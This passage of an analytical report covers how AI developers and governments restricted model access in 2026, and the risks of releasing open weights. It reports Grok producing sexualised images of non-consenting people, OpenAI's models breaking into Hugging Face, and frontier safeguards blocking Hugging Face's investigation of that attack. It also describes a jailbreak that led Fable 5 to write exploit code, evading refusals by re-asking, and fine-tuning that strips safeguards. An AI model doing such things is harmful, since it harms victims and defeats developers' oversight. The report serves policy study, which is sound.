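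The rule can also reach companies few people would consider a threat. As worded, it seems to cover Volvo Cars, the Swedish car maker, because the Chinese company Geely owns most of its shares. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

An ownership rule mostly stops subsidiaries that report their owners truthfully, and this one did much less against companies that hid who they were. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba all came to light after September 2025 and used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Those companies are based in China, so the older list already excluded them.

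### Grok's limits by payment and place

xAI restricted its Grok model by place for a different reason. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women so that they appeared in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in the eleven days to January 8. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 appeared to show children. The second figure comes from roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could have moved it by about 20% in either direction.

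On January 9, xAI limited image requests to Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. A payment card makes a user easier to trace and deters people who are only curious, but someone who pays can make as many images as before. On January 14, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes for any user, including subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

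Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then uploaded photographs of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualised versions. They often told it that the person in the picture had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. With so few requests, the fall from 82% to 67% may be due to chance. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing such pictures in large numbers.

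The measurements before and after count different things, since one is a number of published images and the other a share of test requests. Together they suggest that the limits greatly reduced the number of sexualised images in public view, but the chance that the chatbot would make one stayed high, so mostly N fell in the formula N × p. The images also cause harm where the victim lives, so a block based on the user's location does not protect a woman in Britain from someone in a country without such a law.

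### The executive order of June 2

In the United States, the federal government began helping to decide who could use new models in June 2026. Officials had grown more worried since April, when Anthropic warned that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington, but acknowledged some truth in the warning.

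On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to create secret tests for advanced cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days and work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

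The 30 days in the order come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners. Many reports describe them as 30 days before public release, but the public could wait considerably longer. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners on June 9. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including that of its own foreign employees. The law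 firm HSF Kramer reports in *License to model* (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. It seems to have had no practical alternative. If 100 million people had to prove their citizenship and software could settle 99% of the cases, reviewers would still have to examine a million. At ten minutes each, a thousand reviewers would need about 21 full working days, which is longer than the models were offline. The DMV could ask Cruise to run half as many cars, but Anthropic could meet the limit Commerce chose only by stopping all use.

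The government cited national security, but the letter gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

A developer would normally respond to such a report by fixing its filter. Treating it as an export problem makes more sense if the government feared that foreign hackers would use the same trick to reach Mythos-level abilities. Even then, nationality is a crude way to identify attackers. Like vetting, a nationality limit probably stops mostly the less capable ones, since others can get an American account from a thief or a reseller. It also shuts out every honest foreign user, including Anthropic employees who might have helped fix the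 flaw.

### Whether the law allowed it

Commerce used what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. It invoked a 2018 law's power over emerging technologies and required an individual licence for sharing the models with any foreign national, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chip-making equipment going to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this case as the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

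American export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so much depends on what counts as a release. A user of a hosted model receives its answers but never sees its parameters. An essay in the Harvard Law Review accepts that each answer is plainly released to the user, but points out that the Commerce Department restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. The essay also argues that if the department was concerned about answers foreigners might get in future, potential access is not a release under the department's own guidance.

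The government's case is weaker on the facts than on its legal authority. Three days after the letter, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority plausible but found the facts murky.

### Did other models carry the same risk?

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. By this account, a foreign hacker who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could have done the same work that day with Kimi K2.7.

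Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford University security expert and former head of security at Facebook, reached the same conclusion. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). He also said it was about the dumbest thing the administration could do if it wanted to beat China.

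This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. It seems decisive for the technique in the report, but it is weaker as a defence of Fable 5 in general. Anthropic itself described the model behind Fable 5's safeguards as better at breaking into computers than any other available, and it expected somebody to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behavior. An official who heard that the safeguards had failed once, three days after release, could reasonably have wondered what else would get through. That concern would have justified urgent questions and perhaps a short pause, but it does not explain why access would be safe for Americans and not for foreigners.

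Anthropic also objected that the standard was impossible to meet. It said every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness, so a government that recalled models over one such finding would stop nearly all new releases. It still wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law.

### How the restrictions ended

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models, to a set of American organisations that defend networks or run infrastructure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, stayed offline for several more days. This order makes some sense because a few known organisations are much easier to check and monitor than the public.

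The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, after a 19-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. In practice, this change to the safeguards replaced the limit by nationality. The new filter applies to American and foreign users alike, and it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

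| Model | Restriction began | What happened next | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 12, offline for everyone | Public again on July 1 | A stricter filter for all users |
| Mythos 5 | June 12, offline for everyone | Back for some American organisations on June 26; export controls lifted on June 30 | Access for vetted organisations, which Anthropic widened in consultation with the government |
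| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26, about 20 customers | Public on July 9 | General release with OpenAI's safeguards |

Not everyone who had used Mythos 5 regained access when the controls were lifted. On July 9 it was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners with the government. A foreign power company that had used Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its own systems could have been among those that lost access, although the programme's purpose was to protect infrastructure.

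Anthropic also promised that, for future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners earlier access to the models and their safeguards, along with staff to help test them. It promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks when it finds them.

Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The draft considers how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. Such a scale could help a government decide whether a jailbreak calls for a phone call or a shutdown, though the companies drafting it would also be judged by it.

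### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

On June 26, hours before Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. The company had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities, and officials had asked it to start with a small release.

Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing the customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". But *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The June 2 order mentions choosing trusted partners together. Quartz (2026) says that a list curated by the government went beyond that voluntary framework,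 which was not yet finished.

Sol did not reach the Critical tier for cyberattacks. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not put together a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI still gave its own reasons for caution. It said that such tests cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and it wanted to find out whether the new safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

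A preview with 20 trusted organisations can show fairly well whether the model refuses ordinary tasks, because their staff will complain when it does. It produces almost no evidence about misuse, because organisations on a list that officials have seen are among the least likely to attack somebody with the model.

The preview also gave defenders little head start. Sol became public 13 days later. Anthropic had found that serious open-source flaws took two weeks on average to patch, so a customer that found such a flaw on the first day might still have been waiting for the patch when attackers got the same model.

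OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the preview as the fastest route to a wide release. The objection is strongest for defenders, who need time to repair what a model finds, and weaker for customers who got a better programming assistant two weeks late. A short delay to test an unusually capable model is a small burden compared with recalling it from hundreds of millions of people. Delay becomes a problem if every release has to wait for officials who have no fixed deadline.

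During the preview, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. Altman said Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had taken part in the approval, and called it a "collaborative back and forth".

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said. Her objection holds even if every decision was sensible, because a customer left off the list had no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal. The government also had other business with both companies. It was in court with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a national security risk after a dispute over the military use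 of AI, and it was discussing a possible stake in OpenAI. Nobody has shown that the court case or the talks affected the decisions, but published rules would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

The order's deadline fell on August 1. Two days later an official said the voluntary framework was complete, and on August 4 representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review it. The framework covers only closed models, and advisers said the government would not ask for tests of open-weight models for now, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

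The administration kept the framework's text private, sharing the details only with companies that might take part (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The public does not know which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Smaller developers fear rules written in conversation with a few dominant firms, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments, which could affect institutes such as Britain's AISI that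 depend on developers for early access.

The government has decent reasons to keep part of its approval process secret. A published test for cyber abilities would show hostile states what American agencies consider dangerous, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But these reasons don't apply to the length of a review, the grounds for refusing a customer or the appeals process. Drug regulators protect companies' trade secrets and still publish the rules for approving a drug.

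It is also doubtful that the framework is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary in name only. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, likewise told Yicai that companies cannot really refuse once the White House sees a security risk. The events of June support them, since a developer that declines the review knows that Commerce has already used an export letter against a competitor. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* points out that criminal penalties backed that letter.

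Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 3, asking what standards it used and what had justified the controls on Anthropic. They wanted Congress to set public rules in place of changing instructions from the White House. An article in War on the Rocks also argues for a more settled system, with the kind of permanent body the June order was written to avoid. It argues that each unpredictable pause gives businesses and governments a reason to move to Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. If customers do switch, the limit reduces use of one American model by more than it reduces total exposure. It may even make control harder, because the US government cannot order a Chinese developer to tighten a filter.

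### Remote access to advanced chips

In November 2026 the US government also began limiting access by country at data centres. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia's advanced chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A rule in force since November 19 requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

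The rule limits where a company can buy computing power but does not restrict which model it may use. Someone in China who reaches Claude through a VPN does not rent any chips, because Anthropic's suppliers do the computing. A company that loses access to rented chips can still run models on whatever hardware it has in its home country.

Large data centres are far fewer than individual users and much easier to find. But their operators still have to find out who their customers are, and a Chinese company can rent capacity through a subsidiary or an intermediary, just as it can open an account with a developer that way. A company might also stay below the amount that counts as significant at each data centre by spreading its work over several, unless regulators add the purchases together.

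The rule will probably cause delays. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. The rule may also slow distillation somewhat, since a company that has collected millions of Claude's answers still needs chips to train a model on them.

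## What is lost when model weights are released openly

Country blocks, identity checks and usage caps work only if requests must pass through an operator who can refuse them. Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can avoid these limits by running the model themselves. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it can't undo the release once other people have copies.

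### What happens to each control

| Control | Hosted model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Counting users | The operator has a record of every account and request | The developer can count downloads from some websites |
| Knowing who they are | The operator can ask for identity documents or an employer | Anyone can get a copy, and a sign-up form reaches only the first person who downloads it |
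| Capping use | The operator rejects requests above the limit | Use stops only where the user's hardware or money runs out |
| Watching for misuse | The operator can search its logs | Private use leaves no logs that outsiders can see |
| Patching | One update reaches everybody | Each user decides whether to install the new version |
| Withdrawing | The operator switches the model off | The developer can remove its own upload, but other copies keep working |

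Many people use open models through hosts, companies that run the models on their own servers and sell access. A host can apply all six controls to its own customers. Open release therefore leaves the controls to many hosts, each of which decides how strict to be. An attacker can choose the least strict host or run the model privately.

When a developer has no logs of how its model is used, the first sign of misuse may come from a victim. In September and October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran that model on a private machine, DeepSeek had no account to close and no record to give the police.

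The formula for hidden flaws, σ × T, shows why patching is less effective when weights are open. Suppose a flaw lets a model give 100 dangerous answers a day, and the developer publishes a fix after two days. If the model is hosted, the total is 200. If the weights are open, suppose 70% of use moves to the fixed version at once and 30% never does. The old version keeps giving 30 dangerous answers a day, for a total of about 11,000 in the first year. This estimate is optimistic, because people who want the dangerous answers have the least reason to update.

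A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights have been released openly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's releases. OpenAI could roll back the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025 that has had over 3 million downloads a month.

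Users can also change an open model. They can leave out any filter that runs alongside it, and they can weaken its trained refusals by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples they choose. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may make it less safe without noticing.

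### Why downloads do not measure use

In September 2026, the Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3*, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month. The model has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. That is far more than an ordinary computer can load, so surely fewer than 410,000 people were running it at home. Some downloads presumably came from automated systems that fetch the files whenever they start, and others from companies that downloaded a separate copy for each server.

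The download count can also be far too low. A host may download the model once and serve a million customers with it. The page also lists 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones, each with its own downloads, but it can only list versions whose makers say where they came from. If somebody renames the model and builds it into a product, that use can't be traced from the page.

The number of uses, N, and the number of users are therefore unknown for any popular open model. Several methods give partial counts. Services such as OpenRouter, which pass customers' requests on to many models, can count the traffic they handle but not use elsewhere. Casper and colleagues want better forensic tools for tracing a model's origins, which would help identify renamed copies.

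Over seven months, the House committees requested and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They concluded that American companies already use Chinese open models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Evidence from three companies can show how adoption happens, but not how common it is. A random survey would give a better estimate. If 150 of 1,000 companies said they used such a model, the true share would probably be between 13% and 17%. But a company that had unknowingly bought software containing a renamed model would still answer no.

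The Trump administration has considered making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to a Reuters story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for example, would have to say that Alibaba's Qwen powers its customer service agent. The disclosures would show which companies use a model but not how much they use it, and they would miss criminals.

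### What still limits an open model

A licence restrains companies that expect to be sued if they break it. noze's review of the release, *GLM-5.3*, describes the model's licence as close to the very permissive MIT licence, except for one clause with a $10 billion threshold that concerns very large firms. A clause like that can protect Z.ai's income, but it won't stop a ransomware gang from using the model.

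Websites that distribute models can refuse to carry a dangerous one. This makes the model harder for casual users to find, which helps when they cause most of the harm, as with sexualised pictures of classmates. People who already have the file can still pass it on. Laws against what users do with the model still apply, but police looking for a culprit won't have the account records that a hosted service would have kept.

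Export law has little hold on a file that anyone can download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing hardware is the most obvious of these, because running a large model takes a lot of it:

memory needed ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 needs at least ten AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it fits on five but usually loses some quality. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mostly from well-resourced attackers, because few others can run and fine-tune them.

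The hardware barrier is getting lower. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. If the same holds for dangerous abilities, hardware requirements keep them off ordinary home computers for about a year after they first appear.

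Attackers can also rent computing power. In the simulated cyberattacks described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was the weakest of the three, but today's stronger models may soon be as cheap. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. An attacker with $1,000 can afford 21 attempts at $46 each, which gives a 19% chance of at least one success. At $1.19 each, the attacker can afford 840 attempts and is almost certain to succeed at least once.

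### Host first, publish later

Because a developer loses its controls once it releases the weights, it has to do most of its safety work beforehand. It can first run the model as a hosted service and watch what people do with it. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

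According to noze, the weights came out on August 25, three days early. Eleven days is enough time to find common failures, but hardly enough for partners to find flaws in other people's software and get them fixed.

Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems run outside the model, so a user who downloads the weights can run the model without them. A hosted trial with these systems on therefore tests a safer product than the one the developer later publishes. A developer could get more relevant evidence by having testers use the model without them.

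### Attacking the model before release

The other way to prepare is to do what an attacker would do. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by rewarding successful attempts, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

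According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the larger model to the High capability tier and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

Wallace and colleagues found that even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss did worse overall than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" capability level in both biology and cybersecurity. They also found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models, though on most of the biology tests some other open model already scored about as well.

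The first result is fairly strong evidence about the model's risk at release. Few attackers have OpenAI's training system or staff, so the simulated attacker was probably more capable than most real ones. But the weights will be around for years, and training methods, data and the tools a model can use will improve in that time. A model that narrowly passes a test in 2025 may fail it in 2027, when the developer can no longer act on the result.

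The margin should also allow for the missing safeguards. If filters and account bans stop 90% of attempted misuse of a hosted model, an open model could have only a tenth of the hosted model's raw potential for harm to leave the same remaining risk. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that developers of open models should set more cautious triggers in their tests. Z.ai, one of the leading developers of open models, helped write that framework and so has accepted, at least on paper, that open models need a stricter standard.

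### How long built-in safeguards survive

Refusals are the weakest built-in safeguard. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. The House committees estimated that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars of computing. That is little compared with the cost of running a serious attack, and one person who removes the safeguards can share the modified model with everyone.

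A developer can make the model harder to corrupt by keeping dangerous material out of its training data, which leaves less knowledge to unlock. Casper and colleagues report that this filtering works best when it removes a whole technical field, and works poorly for simple tendencies such as toxic language and for very narrow scientific topics. One method needed less than 1% of the computing used for training, but threw out many harmless documents. A filter applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. In cybersecurity, filtering may also remove knowledge that defenders need.

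Kyle O'Brien and colleagues produced the best-known positive result in 2025. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data without biothreat material, and the models' ignorance withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so that attack needed

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

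A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish this training in under nine hours, for perhaps $30 in rent. The filtered models were very resistant by the field's standards, but an attacker could afford to train them for much longer. The attacker's main difficulty would be collecting that much dangerous text. Filtering also doesn't help if the user puts the missing information in the prompt or lets the model search the web.

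Researchers test these methods against different attacks, so it is hard to tell which lasts longest. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis and offers a common test, which it applies to 21 open models and nine kinds of tampering. Casper and colleagues expect no permanent solution. Anyone with enough data and training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to increase how much of both they need.

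### Withholding the strongest model

A developer can also publish a weaker model and keep the best one hosted. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, which it offered only as a hosted model. Epoch AI scores them at 141 and 150 on its index of general ability. Meta, known for its open Llama models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an API. Companies also have commercial reasons to do this, so it is not always clear whether safety played any part.

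Withholding the weights is the most reliable of the measures, because nobody can tamper with weights they don't have. It also gives up the benefits of openness in the cases where researchers would most like to look inside the model.

### Leaks as open release

A leak has the same effect as an open release, except that the developer hasn't prepared for it. Stable Diffusion leaked after 12 days as a hosted model. In February 2023, Meta released its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model was already circulating widely.

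*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* considers restricted downloads unreliable for this reason, though still somewhat useful as a barrier. If a developer sends the weights to 500 approved researchers and each has a 1% chance of passing them on, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. Vetted access to a hosted model can also fail, as when a Discord group got into Mythos Preview, but the operator can shut out an intruder. A developer that shares weights with hundreds of people should therefore test the model as if it were releasing the weights publicly.

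### How far open models trail closed ones

A limit on a closed model keeps an ability from a determined attacker only until someone releases an open model with the same ability. The length of that delay depends on how one measures it.

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI calculated the gap for each day by finding the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of statistical resamplings. If its actual score must be higher, the average gap is six months. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months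 old.

Open models may also look better on public tests than they are, because their developers can tune them to those tests. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

| Open models measured | Measure | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 | Epoch AI |
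| January to May 2026 | General index | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Releases from January to September 2025 | Cyber tests | 6 to 10 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Cyber tests | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

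The latest estimate, from AISI, is that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, where developers have imposed the strictest limits. It is based on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

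Even for one model, GLM-5.3, assessments of hacking ability vary widely. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, 84.5% to 83.6%. On 869 tasks that required a working exploit, it solved 130 within six hours and Sol solved 293. But the House committees cite an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

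GLM-5.3's weights came out 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. At the pace recorded on Anthropic's dashboard, open-source maintainers would by then have patched only about 400 of the flaws reported to them. Attackers can also use an open model to develop exploits from the fixes themselves. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the update, at about $1,000 each.

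Limits on closed models remain useful even though open models catch up about six months later, because the closed models keep improving too. If the gap stays constant, defenders with access to the best closed model are always about half a year ahead of anyone relying on open models, though the AISI figures suggest the gap may be shrinking.

### The dispute over open release

People who oppose releasing dangerous models openly mostly argue that release cannot be undone. A developer that waits too long loses some months of benefit but can still publish later. AISI says that open release of a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Since nobody can see most of the use, a developer that publishes too early may never find out that it was wrong.

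Supporters of open release point to benefits that closed models can't easily provide. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists independent research, outside audits, lower costs and freedom from dependence on one supplier. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, needs the weights. The developer can't change or switch off an open model that somebody else has built a product on, and no foreign government can order it offline the way Fable 5 was.

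Open weights helped the victim of an attack in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to investigate with American frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the risk research group SaferAI, replies that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both have a point, but the case also suggests a remedy that doesn't require releasing weights: giving attacked companies quick access to a hosted model that will help them.

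The central disagreement is about marginal risk. If criminals can already do the same thing with another open model, a new one adds little risk. OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss. If a rival were certain to publish an equally capable model in three months, holding back would prevent at most three months of extra harm and would delay the benefits by as long.

The argument is sound for a single release, but small increases compound, as they could have with the staged sizes of GPT-2. If each new model raises attackers' success by 10% over the last one, ten models raise it 2.6-fold. The three-month calculation has a similar weakness, since the rival may be publishing only because it expects everyone else to. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, would show the total increase in attackers' success, but it would be unfair to a developer whose model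 added nothing to what people could already download. A regulator could reasonably ask for both comparisons.

Basdevant and colleagues raise a different objection, that safety depends on the whole system and its setting rather than on the model alone. For example, a bank can put filters and access checks around an open model as well as around a closed one. This is a good answer to worries about accidents among responsible users, but it doesn't address attackers, who build their own systems and choose to leave the safeguards out.

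### Positions in 2026

Chinese developers now publish most of the strongest open models. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 is the best of these for hacking, has partly accepted its critics' case. It acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model once the weights were public. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI accepts that open weights can make misuse and accidents worse. It leaves out loss of control over AI, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes this more likely. The framework still favours open release of near-frontier models, subject to stricter tests, and Z.ai has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

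The American government has mostly tried to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes officials weighing purchasing restrictions and security warnings. They had also considered adding more Chinese developers to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that they had not done so by mid-October. Z.ai is already on the list, and Americans can still download its GLM-5.3 model.

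The House committees want the United States to build competitive open models and to find out which Chinese models American companies are running. They worry about espionage, dependence and misuse. An American open model would reduce the risks of espionage and dependence but not of misuse, because attackers could download it as easily as a Chinese one.

Britain's position is more cautious. AISI recognises the benefits of open models and does not call for a ban, but says no current approach guarantees safety. It recommends combining measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access.

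China's government has promoted open models to gain international influence, but the House committees cite reports that it has considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced ones. Such a rule could keep future weights inside China, if none leaked. It would not affect GLM-5.3 or any other model that people abroad have already downloaded.

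## How safety frameworks and laws count deployment scale

Under the framework that Z.ai helped write, developers should test a model more cautiously if they plan to publish its weights. The leading developers of closed models mostly rate a model by its capabilities, and consider who will use it only when they choose safeguards. European law takes the number of users into account to some extent, while California and New York laws use computing power and revenue.

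### What raises a model to a higher tier

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 15, 2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (section 2.2). None of the thresholds includes a number of users or requests. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

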